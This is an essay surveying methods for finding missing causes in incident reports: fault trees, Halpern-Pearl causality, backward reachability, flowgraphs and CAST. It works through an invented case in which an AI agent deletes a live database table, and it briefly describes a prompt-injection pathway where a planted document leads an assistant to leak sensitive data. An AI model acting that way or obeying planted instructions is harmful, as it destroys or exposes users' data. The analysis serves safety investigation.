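On 25 May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine as it took off from Chicago's O'Hare airport. The plane climbed to about 325 feet, rolled left and crashed, killing all 271 people on board and two on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents, published its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979) that December.

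In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB traced the crash to poor maintenance, which damaged the pylon that held the engine to the wing. When the engine tore away, the outer slats on the left wing retracted. Slats are movable panels on the front edge of a wing that let it fly slowly without stalling. The crew also lost the warning systems for stalls and for slats out of position. The left wing then stalled, and the aircraft rolled and crashed.

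Ladkin and Loer listed these events and asked why each had happened. The statement did not explain how the lost warnings contributed, because warnings can affect an aircraft only through what the pilots do, and it mentioned no action by the pilots. The retracted slats did not explain the stall either. In simulator tests described in the report, the aircraft stayed controllable without those slats as long as it flew faster than the left wing's new stall speed of 159 knots.

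The missing factor was that the pilots flew too slowly for the damaged wing. They could not see the wing from the cockpit and received no warning about the slats, so they treated the emergency as an ordinary engine failure and followed the airline's procedure, which called for a lower speed. FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*, an account by the US aviation regulator, reports that the aircraft had reached 172 knots and was slowing down when the wing stalled at 159. Adding this step to the causal chain also shows where the lost warnings fit, because they explain why the pilots did not speed up.

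The body of the NTSB's report described all of this clearly, and only the statement of probable cause left it out. Ladkin and Loer argue that the omission mattered because the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, published a public account that followed the statement and left out the same step. The company denied that the design was deficient and wrote that its back-up for the stall warning exceeded industry standards. But the pilots had stalled a flyable aircraft by following the rules, so Ladkin and Loer conclude that both the back-up and the standards were inadequate.

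The omission was smaller than their analysis suggests. They quote only the probable cause, but the NTSB also listed contributing factors. The last one on the agency's summary page, *American Airlines, Inc., DC-10, N110AA*, is "the intolerance of prescribed operational procedures to this unique emergency", which points to the missing step without stating it. The safety changes that followed did not depend on this wording. The NTSB recommended fully duplicated warning systems, and American Airlines changed its procedure so that crews would keep their speed up after an engine failure.

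The Warsaw report had a similar gap. Its statement of causes covered the crew's decisions, the weather and the design of the brakes, but not the earth bank, which the airport authority had built for radio equipment. The graph in *Unfall-Analyse*, a chapter on accident analysis, narrows to a single event, the collision with the bank, which required both an overrun and a bank in the way. The body of this report also contained the missing fact. The method's developers chose both cases, and in each they compared the official conclusion with evidence from the same report. This is good evidence that the tests catch faulty summaries, but much weaker evidence that they help when investigators never recorded the missing fact.

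### The tests applied to the deleted table

In the invented case of the deleted customer table, the company's first report links the engineer's request to the delete command, and the command to the loss of the records. Both links pass the counterfactual test, so an analyst who used only this test would find nothing wrong. The agent would not have run the command without the request, and the company would still have its records if the command had not run.

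Both links fail the sufficiency test. A company with a working backup can restore a deleted table, so the command alone does not explain why the records were lost for good. The analyst has to add that there was no usable backup, and then explain why. The backup job had been failing for nine days, but that is not enough either, because someone reading the alerts could have had it repaired sooner. By repeating the test, the analyst can trace the loss back to the unread inbox.

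A request to clear test data is also not enough to produce a command on the live database. If the agent had been connected to the test database, it would have deleted only test data, so the analyst finds that the connection setting was wrong. The stopping rule determines whether the analysis continues to the failed migration, because the analyst might accept the wrong setting as a root cause.

The test will probably not reveal that the agent lost the words "test data only". Once the setting is on the list, the command seems to have enough causes, because the agent set out to clear some data and the setting sent its command to the live database. The analyst will find the list insufficient only if they believe that an agent that still had those words would have checked the database first. Most engineers know what a working backup does, but few could confidently say how those three words would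 have changed the agent's behaviour. They are also unlikely to consider the question, because no log recorded the summarising that removed the words.

### Causes that back each other up

Suppose two agents each sent a command to delete the same table, one second apart. The first command deleted it, so there was nothing left for the second to delete. The first command caused the loss but fails the counterfactual test, because without it the second would have deleted the table anyway. It would pass if the analyst defined the effect as the loss of the table at that exact second, but then anything that affected the timing, such as a slow network, would also count as a cause.

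Ladkin and Loer know about this problem and handle such cases individually. In the Warsaw analysis, both the impact and the fire damaged the aircraft, so it would have been damaged even without the fire. The analyst still counts the fire as a cause, because a burning aircraft is by definition sustaining damage.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a general repair in 2001, and Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). In their standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

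The definition requires a model M, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others, and a context u, which fixes everything outside the model. In the 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** X = x and φ both happened.
- **AC2:** There is a set of variables W, with actual values w, and another possible value x′ for X, such that φ does not happen if X changes to x′ while W stays at w. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
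- **AC3:** X is minimal, so that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

X may stand for several variables at once. If W is empty, AC2 is the ordinary counterfactual test. Otherwise, the analyst may freeze other parts of the story as they really were. If the analyst freezes the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Removing Billy's throw makes no difference, whatever the analyst freezes, because Suzy's rock still hits. In the two-agent case, the first command passes AC2 when the analyst freezes the fact that the second command deleted nothing.

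The result is different when two causes act at the same time. If lightning and an arsonist's match both start a forest fire, and either would have been enough, then under the 2015 version the two together are one cause and each is only part of it. This is sensible for an incident report, which should include both.

The repaired definition gives the right answer about Suzy only if the model has separate variables for whose rock hit the bottle. In a model with just the two throws and the broken bottle, her throw and Billy's come out as equal parts of one cause. An analyst must therefore already have the intermediate step in the model to judge the earlier steps correctly, so the definition helps with assessing listed causes but not with finding missing ones.

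Researchers also disagree about the definition. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is right. Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that the two main theories in the Halpern-Pearl tradition violate a principle that a theory of causality should respect. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) builds twelve more definitions from different precise meanings of "sufficient" and recommends one of them. Andreas and Günther (2022) handle causes that had a backup without considering what would have happened in the cause's absence. For most incidents the dispute makes little difference, because Halpern proves that any single cause that passes the ordinary counterfactual test also counts as a cause under all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition.

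### Conditions taken for granted

No list of causes is enough by itself to produce the outcome. In a 1996 research report, Ladkin describes a pilot who pushes the throttle levers forward. The levers move because of the push, but also because his lunch has not fallen into the groove and jammed them. No report can list every such condition, so an analyst has to take some for granted, and any report will pass the sufficiency test if the analyst takes enough for granted. Two competent analysts can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same report, as they might over the lost words in the deleted-table case.

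Ladkin and Loer would include more than most people think necessary. For example, nobody expects pilots to recover from a stall at 100 feet, so a report could easily omit this. They would include it because it might prompt someone to study how to recover in less than 100 feet.

Analysts also use specifications and procedures as the baseline for what normally happens. If following the procedures would have led to an event that did not happen, the analyst adds its absence to the list of causes as a "non-event". For example, if the company's procedures made someone responsible for the backup inbox, the analyst would list the failure to read its alerts. This method works less well for the AI agent itself. Developers can write down how a language model should behave, but its response to a given input can't be deduced from that document.

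In *Sufficient Causes*, Pearl (2019) separates causes from background conditions using the "probability of sufficiency", which is the chance that a factor would have produced the effect in a situation where both the factor and the effect were absent. For a fire that needs both oxygen and a lit match, this probability is high for the match, because oxygen is nearly always present, and low for oxygen, because there is rarely a lit match. This fits everyday speech, but it can mislead an incident investigator. A failing backup has a low probability of sufficiency, because on most days nobody deletes anything, but it is one of the first things the company should repair.

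### Outcomes that are likely but not certain

A language model's responses vary from run to run, so the same agent with the same context may delete a table in one run and ask for confirmation in the next. Even a complete list of causes would then fail Sanders's test of whether the effect "necessarily" occurs.

The counterfactual test can also wrongly exclude causes, because a factor fails it if the effect "could have" occurred without that factor. If an agent that still had the words "test data only" would delete the live table once in fifty runs, a strict reading of the test excludes the loss of those words as a cause. Ladkin and Loer allow analysts to ignore freak events. For example, they do not count a world where a door shuts by itself because all its molecules happen to move the same way as a nearest world. A deletion that happens once in fifty runs is too common to ignore on those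 grounds.

The natural response is to replace both tests with probabilities, in line with Lewis's view that a cause may make its effect much more likely without guaranteeing it. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) note that researchers developed the formal definitions of actual cause mainly for systems without randomness, and propose a version for systems with it. Their method estimates how likely the outcome was to persist if a factor was left as it was, and how likely it was to change if the factor was altered. Like Halpern, they hold other variables at their actual values, but they average over many sets of held variables, while he looks for one set that reveals a dependence. They prove that, under certain conditions, a factor's score is above zero exactly when the factor is an actual cause in Halpern's sense.

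The method needs a working probabilistic model of the whole system, from which the analyst can draw thousands of alternative histories. Models that fit the same data equally well can produce different histories. The sampling can also miss a dependence that appears only in rare circumstances, which is a serious weakness in a search for overlooked steps.

A further difficulty would remain even with a perfect model. Suppose that, with the wrong setting and the words missing, the agent deletes the live table in 30 runs out of 100, compared with 2 out of 100 when it has the full instruction. The loss of the words belongs in the report because it makes the deletion fifteen times as likely. The agent may have left the table alone in the other 70 runs by chance, or its context on the day of the incident may have held something else that made deletion far more likely. In a system without randomness,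 those 70 runs would prove that a cause was missing. Here the analyst cannot tell unless someone suggests a further factor and tests whether it raises the deletion rate.

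## The view that investigators should search backward through a model of the system

Supporters of backward search prefer to derive candidates for a missing cause from a model of the system, because an analyst who finds a list of causes insufficient may still not know what is missing. They work out every combination of events that could produce the outcome in the model, then compare these possible pathways with the reported one. If a condition appears in every possible pathway but not in the report, the report probably has a gap. If the report mentions only one of several possible pathways, someone still has to rule out the others.

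### A fault tree for the deleted table

The best-known model of this kind is the fault tree. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), fault trees were first used on a large scale in the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975 and which a review criticised in 1978. The analyst puts the outcome at the top and breaks it down into the events that could cause it, then breaks down those events the same way. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough. The events at the bottom, which the analyst does not break down further, are called basic events. A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together produce the outcome, with none that could be left out.

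Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, use the "fish doorbell" in Utrecht as an example. Members of the public watch an underwater camera online and ring a bell when they see fish waiting at a lock. The lock operator can also watch the camera. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both miss the fish. The fault tree for this failure has two minimal cut sets, one containing only the electricity failure and the other containing the two human lapses.

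In the invented case of the deleted customer table, the outcome is L, the permanent loss of the records. It needs five things together:

- **D:** the agent sends a delete command
- **S:** the connection setting points at the live database
- **C:** the agent's credential allows deletion
- **N:** no confirmation step interrupts the command
- **B:** the company has no usable backup

Two of these can come about in more than one way. Either the failed migration left the setting pointing at the live database (S₁) or the agent changed the setting itself (S₂). Either the backup job was failing (B₁) or the deletion destroyed the backup too (B₂). The whole tree is therefore:

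L = D ∧ (S₁ ∨ S₂) ∧ C ∧ N ∧ (B₁ ∨ B₂)

Multiplying out the brackets gives four minimal cut sets of five events each:

| Minimal cut set | Origin of the wrong setting | Reason for the missing backup |
|---|---|---|
| D, S₁, C, N, B₁ | Migration | Backup job failing |
| D, S₁, C, N, B₂ | Migration | Backup deleted too |
| D, S₂, C, N, B₁ | Agent | Backup job failing |
| D, S₂, C, N, B₂ | Agent | Backup deleted too |

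Each set is minimal because the company would still have its records if any one of the five events had not happened.

The company's first report contains only one of the basic events, D. The credential and the missing confirmation step belong to all four sets, so the report omits necessary conditions whichever way the incident happened. An analyst using the sufficiency test could also have found them, but might have taken them for granted because the credential had always been that powerful. Someone who draws the tree has to ask what would have stopped the command, and either a less powerful credential or a confirmation step would have done so.

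The tree also leads to two questions that are missing from the report. The setting's change history should show whether the migration or the agent changed it last, and the storage provider's records should show whether anyone deleted a backup. The answers affect the repair, because a more careful migration would not help if the agent had switched databases by itself, and a working backup job would not help if the agent could delete the backups. The possibility of deleted backups is realistic, since PocketOS kept them on the same volume as its live data.

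### Causes beneath the basic events

None of the four cut sets includes the lost words "test data only". The delete command is a basic event in the tree, so there is no branch for the reasons the agent sent it. The unread inbox is missing for the same reason, because the failing backup job is also a basic event. The tree also leaves out a condition for that event to explain the loss. A job that has failed for nine days should leave a ten-day-old copy, so the failure explains the loss of the whole table only if the company had already discarded its older copies.

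An analyst could add the lost instruction to the tree by breaking D down further. The agent sends the command if someone asks it to clear data (R) and one of three other things is true: the engineer never mentioned a restriction (I₁), the restriction dropped out of the agent's context (I₂), or the agent still had it but did not check which database it was using (I₃). Replacing D with R ∧ (I₁ ∨ I₂ ∨ I₃) produces twelve minimal cut sets of six events each, and four of them include I₂. But only an analyst who knows that scaffolding summarises long contexts would think of I₂, and the list of cut sets covers only the events that the analyst put in the tree.

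Fault trees also leave out the order of events. In the doctoral thesis *Hazard Elimination Using Backwards Reachability Techniques in Discrete and Hybrid Models* (Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 2001), Neogi points out that AND and OR gates carry no information about time and that the trees do not represent changes of state. Suppose the agent sent its delete command to the test database and switched the setting to the live one a minute later. Both D and S₂ happened, so the tree would show them as contributing to the loss, although the command never affected the live table.

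### From possible routes to actual causes

A minimal cut set describes how a system could fail, whereas an incident report has to state what caused one failure. In July 2026 Caltais and colleagues connected the two by applying all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition of actual cause to fault trees. They proved that if every event in a minimal cut set happened, each one is an actual cause of the outcome under the first two versions. The reverse also holds for trees in which no event feeds into more than one gate, such as the deleted-table tree, so a basic event there is a cause only if it belongs to a minimal cut set whose events all happened.

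The fish doorbell shows how this method separates causes from events that merely coincided with the failure. If the electricity fails and the public misses the fish while the operator is alert, only the cut set containing the electricity failure is complete. The public's lapse could have mattered in other circumstances, but it did not cause this failure.

The versions differ when two routes are complete at once, for example if the backup job was failing and the deletion also destroyed the older copies. Under the first two versions, B₁ and B₂ are separate causes, while under the 2015 version they are parts of one cause, like the lightning and the arsonist's match.

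With this result, investigators who trust their tree only have to establish which basic events happened. They can then identify the causes from the tree without testing each one separately. The proof doesn't cover events missing from the tree, but Caltais and colleagues suggest a way to think about them. In the Halpern-Pearl framework, an analyst may suppose that an intermediate event happened although nothing beneath it did. Caltais and colleagues interpret this as the possibility that the modeller missed a cause.

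An analyst could use that interpretation as a check by asking, for example, how the company could have no usable backup even if the job ran every night and nobody deleted anything. One answer is that the job writes almost empty files, as GitLab's appeared to do. The check prompts the analyst to look for a third branch under B, but the analyst still has to think of it.

### Backward reachability

To handle order and change, engineers use models made of states and transitions. A state records the value of everything the model tracks at one moment, and a transition is an event that turns one state into another. Backward reachability is a procedure for finding all the states from which harm can follow. The analyst starts with the set of harmful states, H, and repeatedly adds every state that can lead into the set in one step:

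B₀ = H

Bₖ₊₁ = Bₖ ∪ Pre(Bₖ)

Here Pre(X) means all the states with a transition into X. If a round adds no new states, the analyst has found every state that can lead to harm. If the set includes an initial state, the model contains a route from normal operation to the harmful outcome. The analyst can stop there if the only question is whether such a route exists, but comparing all the routes requires continuing the search.

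For the deleted table, the model might include the connection setting, the backup, the table itself and whether the agent's context still contains "test data only". Suppose it also includes a rule that an agent with those words in its context would check the database before deleting anything. In the harmful state, the table and the backup are gone. One step earlier, the table exists, but the setting points at the live database, there is no usable backup and the words are missing from the context.

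That state has several possible predecessors. In one, the words are still there and the scaffolding is about to summarise them away. In another, the setting is still correct and the migration is about to fail. The search finds the lost instruction because the model includes a variable for it. Without that variable, the search would miss it, as the first fault tree did.

### Petri nets and the railway crossing

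Nancy Leveson and Janice Stolzy developed an early version of this search for software at the University of California, Irvine. They first set out the procedure in a conference paper, *Analyzing Safety and Fault Tolerance Using Time Petri Nets*. *Safety Analysis Using Petri Nets* (Leveson and Stolzy, 1987) then applied it to real-time control systems. Leveson later proposed examining controls instead of chains of events.

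A Petri net is a diagram of conditions, called places, and events, called transitions. A token in a place means the condition holds. A transition can fire when all its input places hold enough tokens. When it fires, it removes those tokens and puts new ones in its output places. The arrangement of tokens at any moment is the state of the system. Because a place can stand for any kind of condition, a single net can include people, machinery and software.

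Leveson and Stolzy search backward by swapping the inputs and outputs of every transition and running the net from the harmful state. They prove that the original net can reach the harmful state if and only if the reversed net can get from there to the starting state. They leave timing out at first, which may add routes that are impossible at the system's real speeds but cannot remove any that are possible.

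Their example is a railway crossing with a computer-controlled gate, and the harmful state is a train at the crossing while the gate is up. The search showed that the first design allowed this even if nothing broke, because the train could arrive before the gate was down. They added an interlock, a device that forces one event to happen before another, which made the harmful state unreachable in normal operation.

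They then added failures as a special kind of transition and searched again. Any one of three failures could lead to the harmful state: the driver ignored the warning signal, the gate rose too early, or the computer sent a false signal to raise it. After a real accident at such a crossing, investigators who blamed the gate would need to rule out errors by the driver and the software.

The full search is often too large to complete, so Leveson and Stolzy go back only as far as the first "critical" state, a safe state from which one path leads to harm and another does not. The designer then blocks the harmful path. Leveson and Stolzy argue that "it does no harm to eliminate a hazard which never existed", so it doesn't matter whether the system could actually have reached the critical state.

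Investigators cannot use this short cut in the same way, because reporting an impossible route gives a false explanation, whereas adding a safeguard against an impossible accident does little harm. Stopping at the nearest critical state also leaves out how the system got there. For the deleted table, that state is the moment just before the delete command, when the agent could still have stopped to ask. An investigator who went no further back would learn little beyond what was in the company's first report.

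### The dynamic flowgraph method

Control software often works in loops, in which a program's output changes the readings it receives next. *The dynamic flowgraph methodology for assessing the dependability of embedded software systems* (Garrett, Guarro and Apostolakis, 1995) describes a method for identifying how a chosen event could occur in such a system, and for deciding what to test. The analyst draws a network of variables, gives each a few possible values (a temperature might be low, normal or high), and specifies how some variables determine others. The analyst then picks an outcome and traces it back through the network one time step at a time.

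The results are called prime implicants. They resemble minimal cut sets, but each entry gives a variable's value at a particular time, and that value need not be a fault. Björkman and Karanta (2011) calculate prime implicants in *A Dynamic Flowgraph Methodology Approach Based on Binary Decision Diagrams*, using a compact way to store logical formulas. They note that one model can combine errors in software logic with hardware failures.

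For the deleted table, a prime implicant might be that the context grew too long at step one, the scaffolding summarised it at step two, and the setting pointed at the live database at step three, when the agent sent its command. A long context and a summary are part of normal operation, so a list of failures would probably omit them, but in a flowgraph they are values that a variable can take. Many of the missing steps in AI incidents may be like these, with every component doing what its developers intended.

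The nuclear industry took an interest in the method. Guarro, Yau and Motamed (1996), in *Development of Tools for Safety Analysis of Control Software in Advanced Reactors*, worked on it for the NRC, and Milici, Mulvihill and Guarro (2001), in *Extending the Dynamic Flowgraph Methodology (DFM) to Model Human Performance*, added the behaviour of people and teams to it. NRC-sponsored researchers later concluded that conventional trees might not model digital control systems satisfactorily, and ranked the flowgraph method as one of the two most promising alternatives. Their criteria were subjective and based on reported experience, so the ranking reflects specialists' opinion, which is weaker evidence than a trial in which the method found causes that a fault tree had missed.

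### Risk pathways for AI systems

Probabilistic risk assessment combines models like these with estimates of how likely and how severe each outcome would be. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for general-purpose AI developed at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. This version is meant for forecasting harm, but investigators could also use its way of tracing pathways.

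Assessors trace each pathway forward from a feature of the AI system, such as a capability, an area of knowledge or a kind of access, to the harm that could follow, and backward from a harm to what would have made it possible. In one example, an assistant can add outside documents to the collection it consults. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the assistant retrieves it during a routine query, then forwards sensitive data to someone who should not have it. An assessor could trace this pathway forward from the assistant's ability to take in documents or backward from the leak.

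Wisakanto and colleagues argue that searching in both directions helps assessors judge whether the forward analysis is complete. In the case of the deleted table, someone who works backward from the lost records soon arrives at the missing backup, but may stop at the delete command. Someone who works forward from the fact that the scaffolding summarises long contexts could ask what happens when a summary omits an instruction, and would then trace the effects to the delete command. If a step turns up in only one direction, the assessor has reason to extend the search in the other, though both searches will miss any step that the assessor does not know about.

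The framework covers a very wide range of harms, but in less detail. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, and they do not think anyone can list every way AI could cause harm. For a single incident, their categories would be more useful for suggesting pathways than for working out what happened minute by minute. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, call the approach robust and defensible, but Wisakanto co-wrote their paper.

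### Fault trees drafted by language models

Building a model of the system takes time and expertise, so several researchers have tried to use AI for part of the work. In a four-week project for a BlueDot course in 2024, Simon Mylius proposed using language models to infer possible causes from incident reports. The aim was to collect data on causes across many past incidents. A language model that works only from a finished report can suggest causes the report omits, but it cannot check whether they were present.

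By 2026 the proposals were more structured. *Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition* (Kim, Souza and colleagues, 2026), from Idaho National Laboratory, presents a method in which a language model reads a description of a reactor system and lists its functions, arrangements, components and ways of failing. An engineer reviews and corrects the list, and fixed rules then convert it into a fault tree. The engineer can therefore catch a missing pump before the tree is built, when the omission is easier to see.

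Kim and colleagues also propose a way to measure how complete a drafted tree is. Because two trees can look different and mean the same thing, the method compares the draft's minimal cut sets with those of a reference tree drawn by experts. Precision is the share of the draft's sets that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's sets that appear in the draft. If a draft of the deleted-table tree left out the possibility that the agent changed the setting, it would have two cut sets, both among the four in the reference. Its precision would be 100 per cent and its recall 50 per cent.

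Omitting a condition that every route needs has a more drastic effect. A draft without the confirmation step would have four cut sets of four events each. None would match the reference exactly, so precision and recall would both be zero. For such cases, Kim and colleagues add a measure of partial overlap, the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of events two sets share by the number in either:

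J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here each drafted set would score 4/5, or 0.8, against its nearest match, and the one event that differs is the missing condition. Kim and colleagues still plan to try the method on real nuclear cases. Investigators would also have no reference tree after a new kind of incident, a problem that a laboratory can avoid.

Siddique (2026) warns in *The Competence Shadow* that an AI draft can make the final analysis worse. Engineers who start from a draft tend to stay within its categories, spend their time checking what is there, and doubt any hazard they think of that the draft omits. Managers who see a draft produced in minutes may also allow less time for the work. These claims fit older experiments in which people shown an incomplete fault tree underestimated what was missing, but they are a theory based on research into automation in general. Siddique's figure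 of 60 to 70 per cent of effort spent on checking, for instance, is an estimate.

Siddique also cites studies of accuracy. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64 per cent of a language model's responses about hazards, while Qi and colleagues judged between 19 and 37 per cent of the scenarios from four models to be valid. Those models are out of date, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones. The argument about people's attention does not depend on these figures, and a more accurate draft might make engineers even less likely to look beyond it.

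Siddique's proposed remedy is to change the order of work. In one arrangement, the engineer finishes an analysis alone and then asks the AI for gaps. *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* (Shentu and Trapp, 2026) applies a similar principle to a car's lane-keeping system, in which the analyst leads the work and the language model suggests further causes for an existing tree. In another of Siddique's arrangements, the engineer and the AI work separately and someone combines the results, which removes every effect except time pressure.

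The second arrangement seems well suited to incidents. An investigator could use the method from Idaho to compare the two lists of cut sets, treating neither as the reference, and look into every set that appears in only one. Agreement between the lists would be less informative, because if both were based on a system description that left out context summarisation, both would probably leave it out too.

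### AI models as parts of a system

Critics object that a fault tree needs parts with known ways of failing, which an AI model lacks. Wisakanto and colleagues contrast AI with a power grid, which engineers can divide into generators, lines and transformers, each with a known or estimated failure rate. Nobody can yet divide a neural network this way. An AI system can also fail in ways its developers never considered. Jackson and colleagues add that classical risk assessment assumes people can specify most failure modes in advance, an assumption they consider a poor fit for language models in open-ended settings.

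The objection is strongest against forecasts. An analyst predicting how often agents will delete live tables needs to know how often they send bad commands. After an incident, the command has already been sent, so the investigator needs only the structure of the tree. Most of that structure is also familiar engineering. In the deleted-table tree, a competent administrator can inspect the credential, the confirmation step and the backup.

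An analyst can assume that the AI model could send any command its tools and credentials allow. Leveson and Stolzy treated failures in much the same way, as events that could happen without any cause in the net. S₂ enters the deleted-table tree under this assumption, because an agent with permission to change its own connection setting can do so without any component breaking.

This approach requires a record of what the agent can do, which may differ from what its developers intended. Artifactory's purpose was to let OpenAI's agents install software, but their permissions also let them write files there. A model that included those permissions could have contained a route by which the agents could exchange messages, which a model based only on Artifactory's purpose would have missed. Neither model would have included the unknown flaw that later let agents reach the internet, unless the analyst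 had assumed that any component might have such a flaw. Neogi states that results from a model apply to the real system only if the two match.

Assuming the worst also leaves out the agent's reasons. It can show that an agent was able to delete the table, but not whether the agent had lost an instruction, misread one or ignored one. A developer who wants to change the agent's behaviour needs that part of the pathway most.

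### The number of states

The other main objection is that realistic models are too large to search. A model with n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ possible states, so 40 variables give about a trillion. An agent's context has far more possible states, since a text of 1,000 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 could take 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ forms.

Searching backward does not always help. Leveson and Stolzy acknowledge that the time and memory needed to analyse a general Petri net can grow exponentially. If the harmful state is unreachable, the backward search can be larger than the forward one and may never end. Neogi writes that most real systems have an enormous number of backward paths, even counting only those that end in harm. The usual reply is to go back only far enough to make the design safe, but this is of little use to investigators for the reasons given above.

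Neogi's own answer is to convert the state model into a matrix, so that each step backward takes a single matrix operation. The thesis also proves that the method removes only hazardous behaviour from a design. Neogi applied the method in full to an aircraft's altitude switch, but only to part of a larger system, a European program that warns of conflicts between aircraft. The results therefore don't show whether the method could handle a system as large as a company's network of AI agents.

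Another reply is to merge states that differ only in unimportant ways. For the deleted table, an analyst could replace the full text of the context with a yes-or-no variable for whether it contains "test data only". This makes the search easy, but the analyst has to know beforehand that those words might matter. An analyst who instead merged all contexts of the same length would have an equally small model but would never find the lost instruction.

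Investigators do have one advantage over designers, because they know part of what happened. If logs establish the state of the system at noon and again at five past, the search only has to connect the two. The history of the connection setting and the storage provider's records could reduce the four cut sets for the deleted table to one. The twelve sets of the expanded tree are harder to narrow. A copy of the engineer's original message would rule out I₁, but without a log of the summarising, the remaining evidence could fit either an agent that had lost the words or one that had kept them and failed to check. The investigator would have to report both routes as possible.

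## The view that investigators should examine controls, not chains of events

Nancy Leveson helped develop backward search for software in the 1980s, but she now wants investigators to start from the idea that accidents happen when the people, rules and devices meant to keep a system within safe limits fail to do so. On this view, an investigator can link every event to the one before it and still miss the failure of control that led to the accident.

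### The Moerdijk explosion

The main example in Leveson (2026), *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, is a reactor explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, on 3 June 2014, during a restart after maintenance. Operators warmed the reactor with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and gave off gas. When the liquid in a connected vessel rose too high, an automatic device closed the outlet to the exhaust system to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it.

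Each event explains the next, and the safety devices all worked as designed. But the chain doesn't explain why everyone at the plant believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but nobody repeated the tests as the catalyst's composition changed over the years. The new composition had already led to similar incidents at other Shell sites. An investigator who stopped at the chemistry might change the warming procedure, but the company would still have no reliable way to check the next change of material.

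Leveson objects that methods built around failures do not prompt analysts to look for the missing tests, although an analyst could add them to a causal graph. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of enforcing constraints, such as a maximum pressure. A controller (a person, program or organisation) sends instructions called control actions. It chooses them using a process model, which is its picture of the current state of whatever it controls, and it uses feedback to keep that picture up to date.

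A control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller gives it when doing so creates a hazard, doesn't give it when it is needed, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late. At Moerdijk, the operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot. They thought it was starting up too slowly, and no instrument showed them how fast the temperature was rising.

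### CAST, step by step

Leveson's method for investigating accidents with this model is CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) tries it on a real AI incident. A health system had used a machine-learning model to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Engineers trained the model on past insurance claims to predict costs, which stood in for medical need. The programme automatically enrolled patients who scored above the 97th percentile and sent those above the 55th to a doctor for evaluation. A later analysis found that Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score.

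The chain of events is short and has no obvious gap. Some groups use less medical care than they need, so their claims are low, the model underestimates their need, and they miss out on the programme.

The analyst first names the loss, the hazard and the constraint that the system broke. Here the loss is injury or death, the hazard is that high-risk patients are not enrolled, and the constraint is that the system must enrol them. The analyst also lists the events.

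Investigators then draw the control structure, with control actions running down and feedback running up. Engineers train the model, administrators approve it, and the model and the doctors determine who enters the programme.

The analyst then asks what each controller was responsible for, what it did, what it believed and what feedback it lacked, usually working from the bottom of the drawing upwards. The administrators were responsible for distributing medical resources well. They approved a model they could not inspect and received no information about how well it worked in use. The engineers knew little about the medical and social setting and had no better measure of need. The doctors trusted the model and showed a similar bias in their own decisions.

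The analyst then looks for flaws in the whole structure. Doctors, administrators and engineers all lacked feedback on the model's performance, which explains how the error could persist. Walsh and Schulker suggest tracking the number of active chronic conditions among enrolled patients. The doctors and administrators also knew things about patients that could have improved the model, but they did not know how it assigned scores.

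The last step is to recommend changes. One option was to have the model advise doctors instead of enrolling patients itself, but this would help only if the doctors did not share the model's bias. An investigator who had only the chain of events would probably have recommended replacing the cost measure, and might not have noticed that the same people would be no better at noticing the next model's errors.

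### A different test of completeness

According to course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, a CAST analyst should record every component's safety responsibilities, unsafe control actions, context, and process model flaws. By this standard, an account is incomplete if any of these entries is blank for a controller, or if nobody has established what happened to a control action or piece of feedback in transit.

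Leveson applied the standard to the Dutch Safety Board's report on Moerdijk. Where she could not obtain the information she needed, her *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* lists the questions that the investigators should have asked. For instance, the report does not explain why the plant's control software gave operators so little help during a restart, and it gives little information about how the design flaws passed review. Leveson thinks the Board did an excellent job of going beyond a list of failures, so even a good report can leave many questions unanswered. The investigation had already closed, so the exercise shows that CAST produces specific questions but not that the answers would have changed the explanation.

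In the invented case of the deleted customer table, there are two hazards. An agent can delete live data that nobody asked it to delete, and the company has no recent copy of its records. The second hazard had existed for nine days before the agent did anything. A first attempt at the controllers might look like this:

| Controller | Responsibility | What it did | What it believed | Feedback it lacked |
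|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Delete only test data | Sent a delete command to the live database | Unknown | Which database the command would reach |
| Engineer | Give the agent a safe task | Asked it to clear test data | That the agent would touch only test data | That the setting was wrong and the restriction had dropped out |
| Whoever ran the migration | Leave the connection setting correct | Left it pointing at the live database | Unknown | Unknown |
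| Nobody named | Keep a usable backup | Did nothing for nine days | Unknown | The alerts, which went to an unread inbox |

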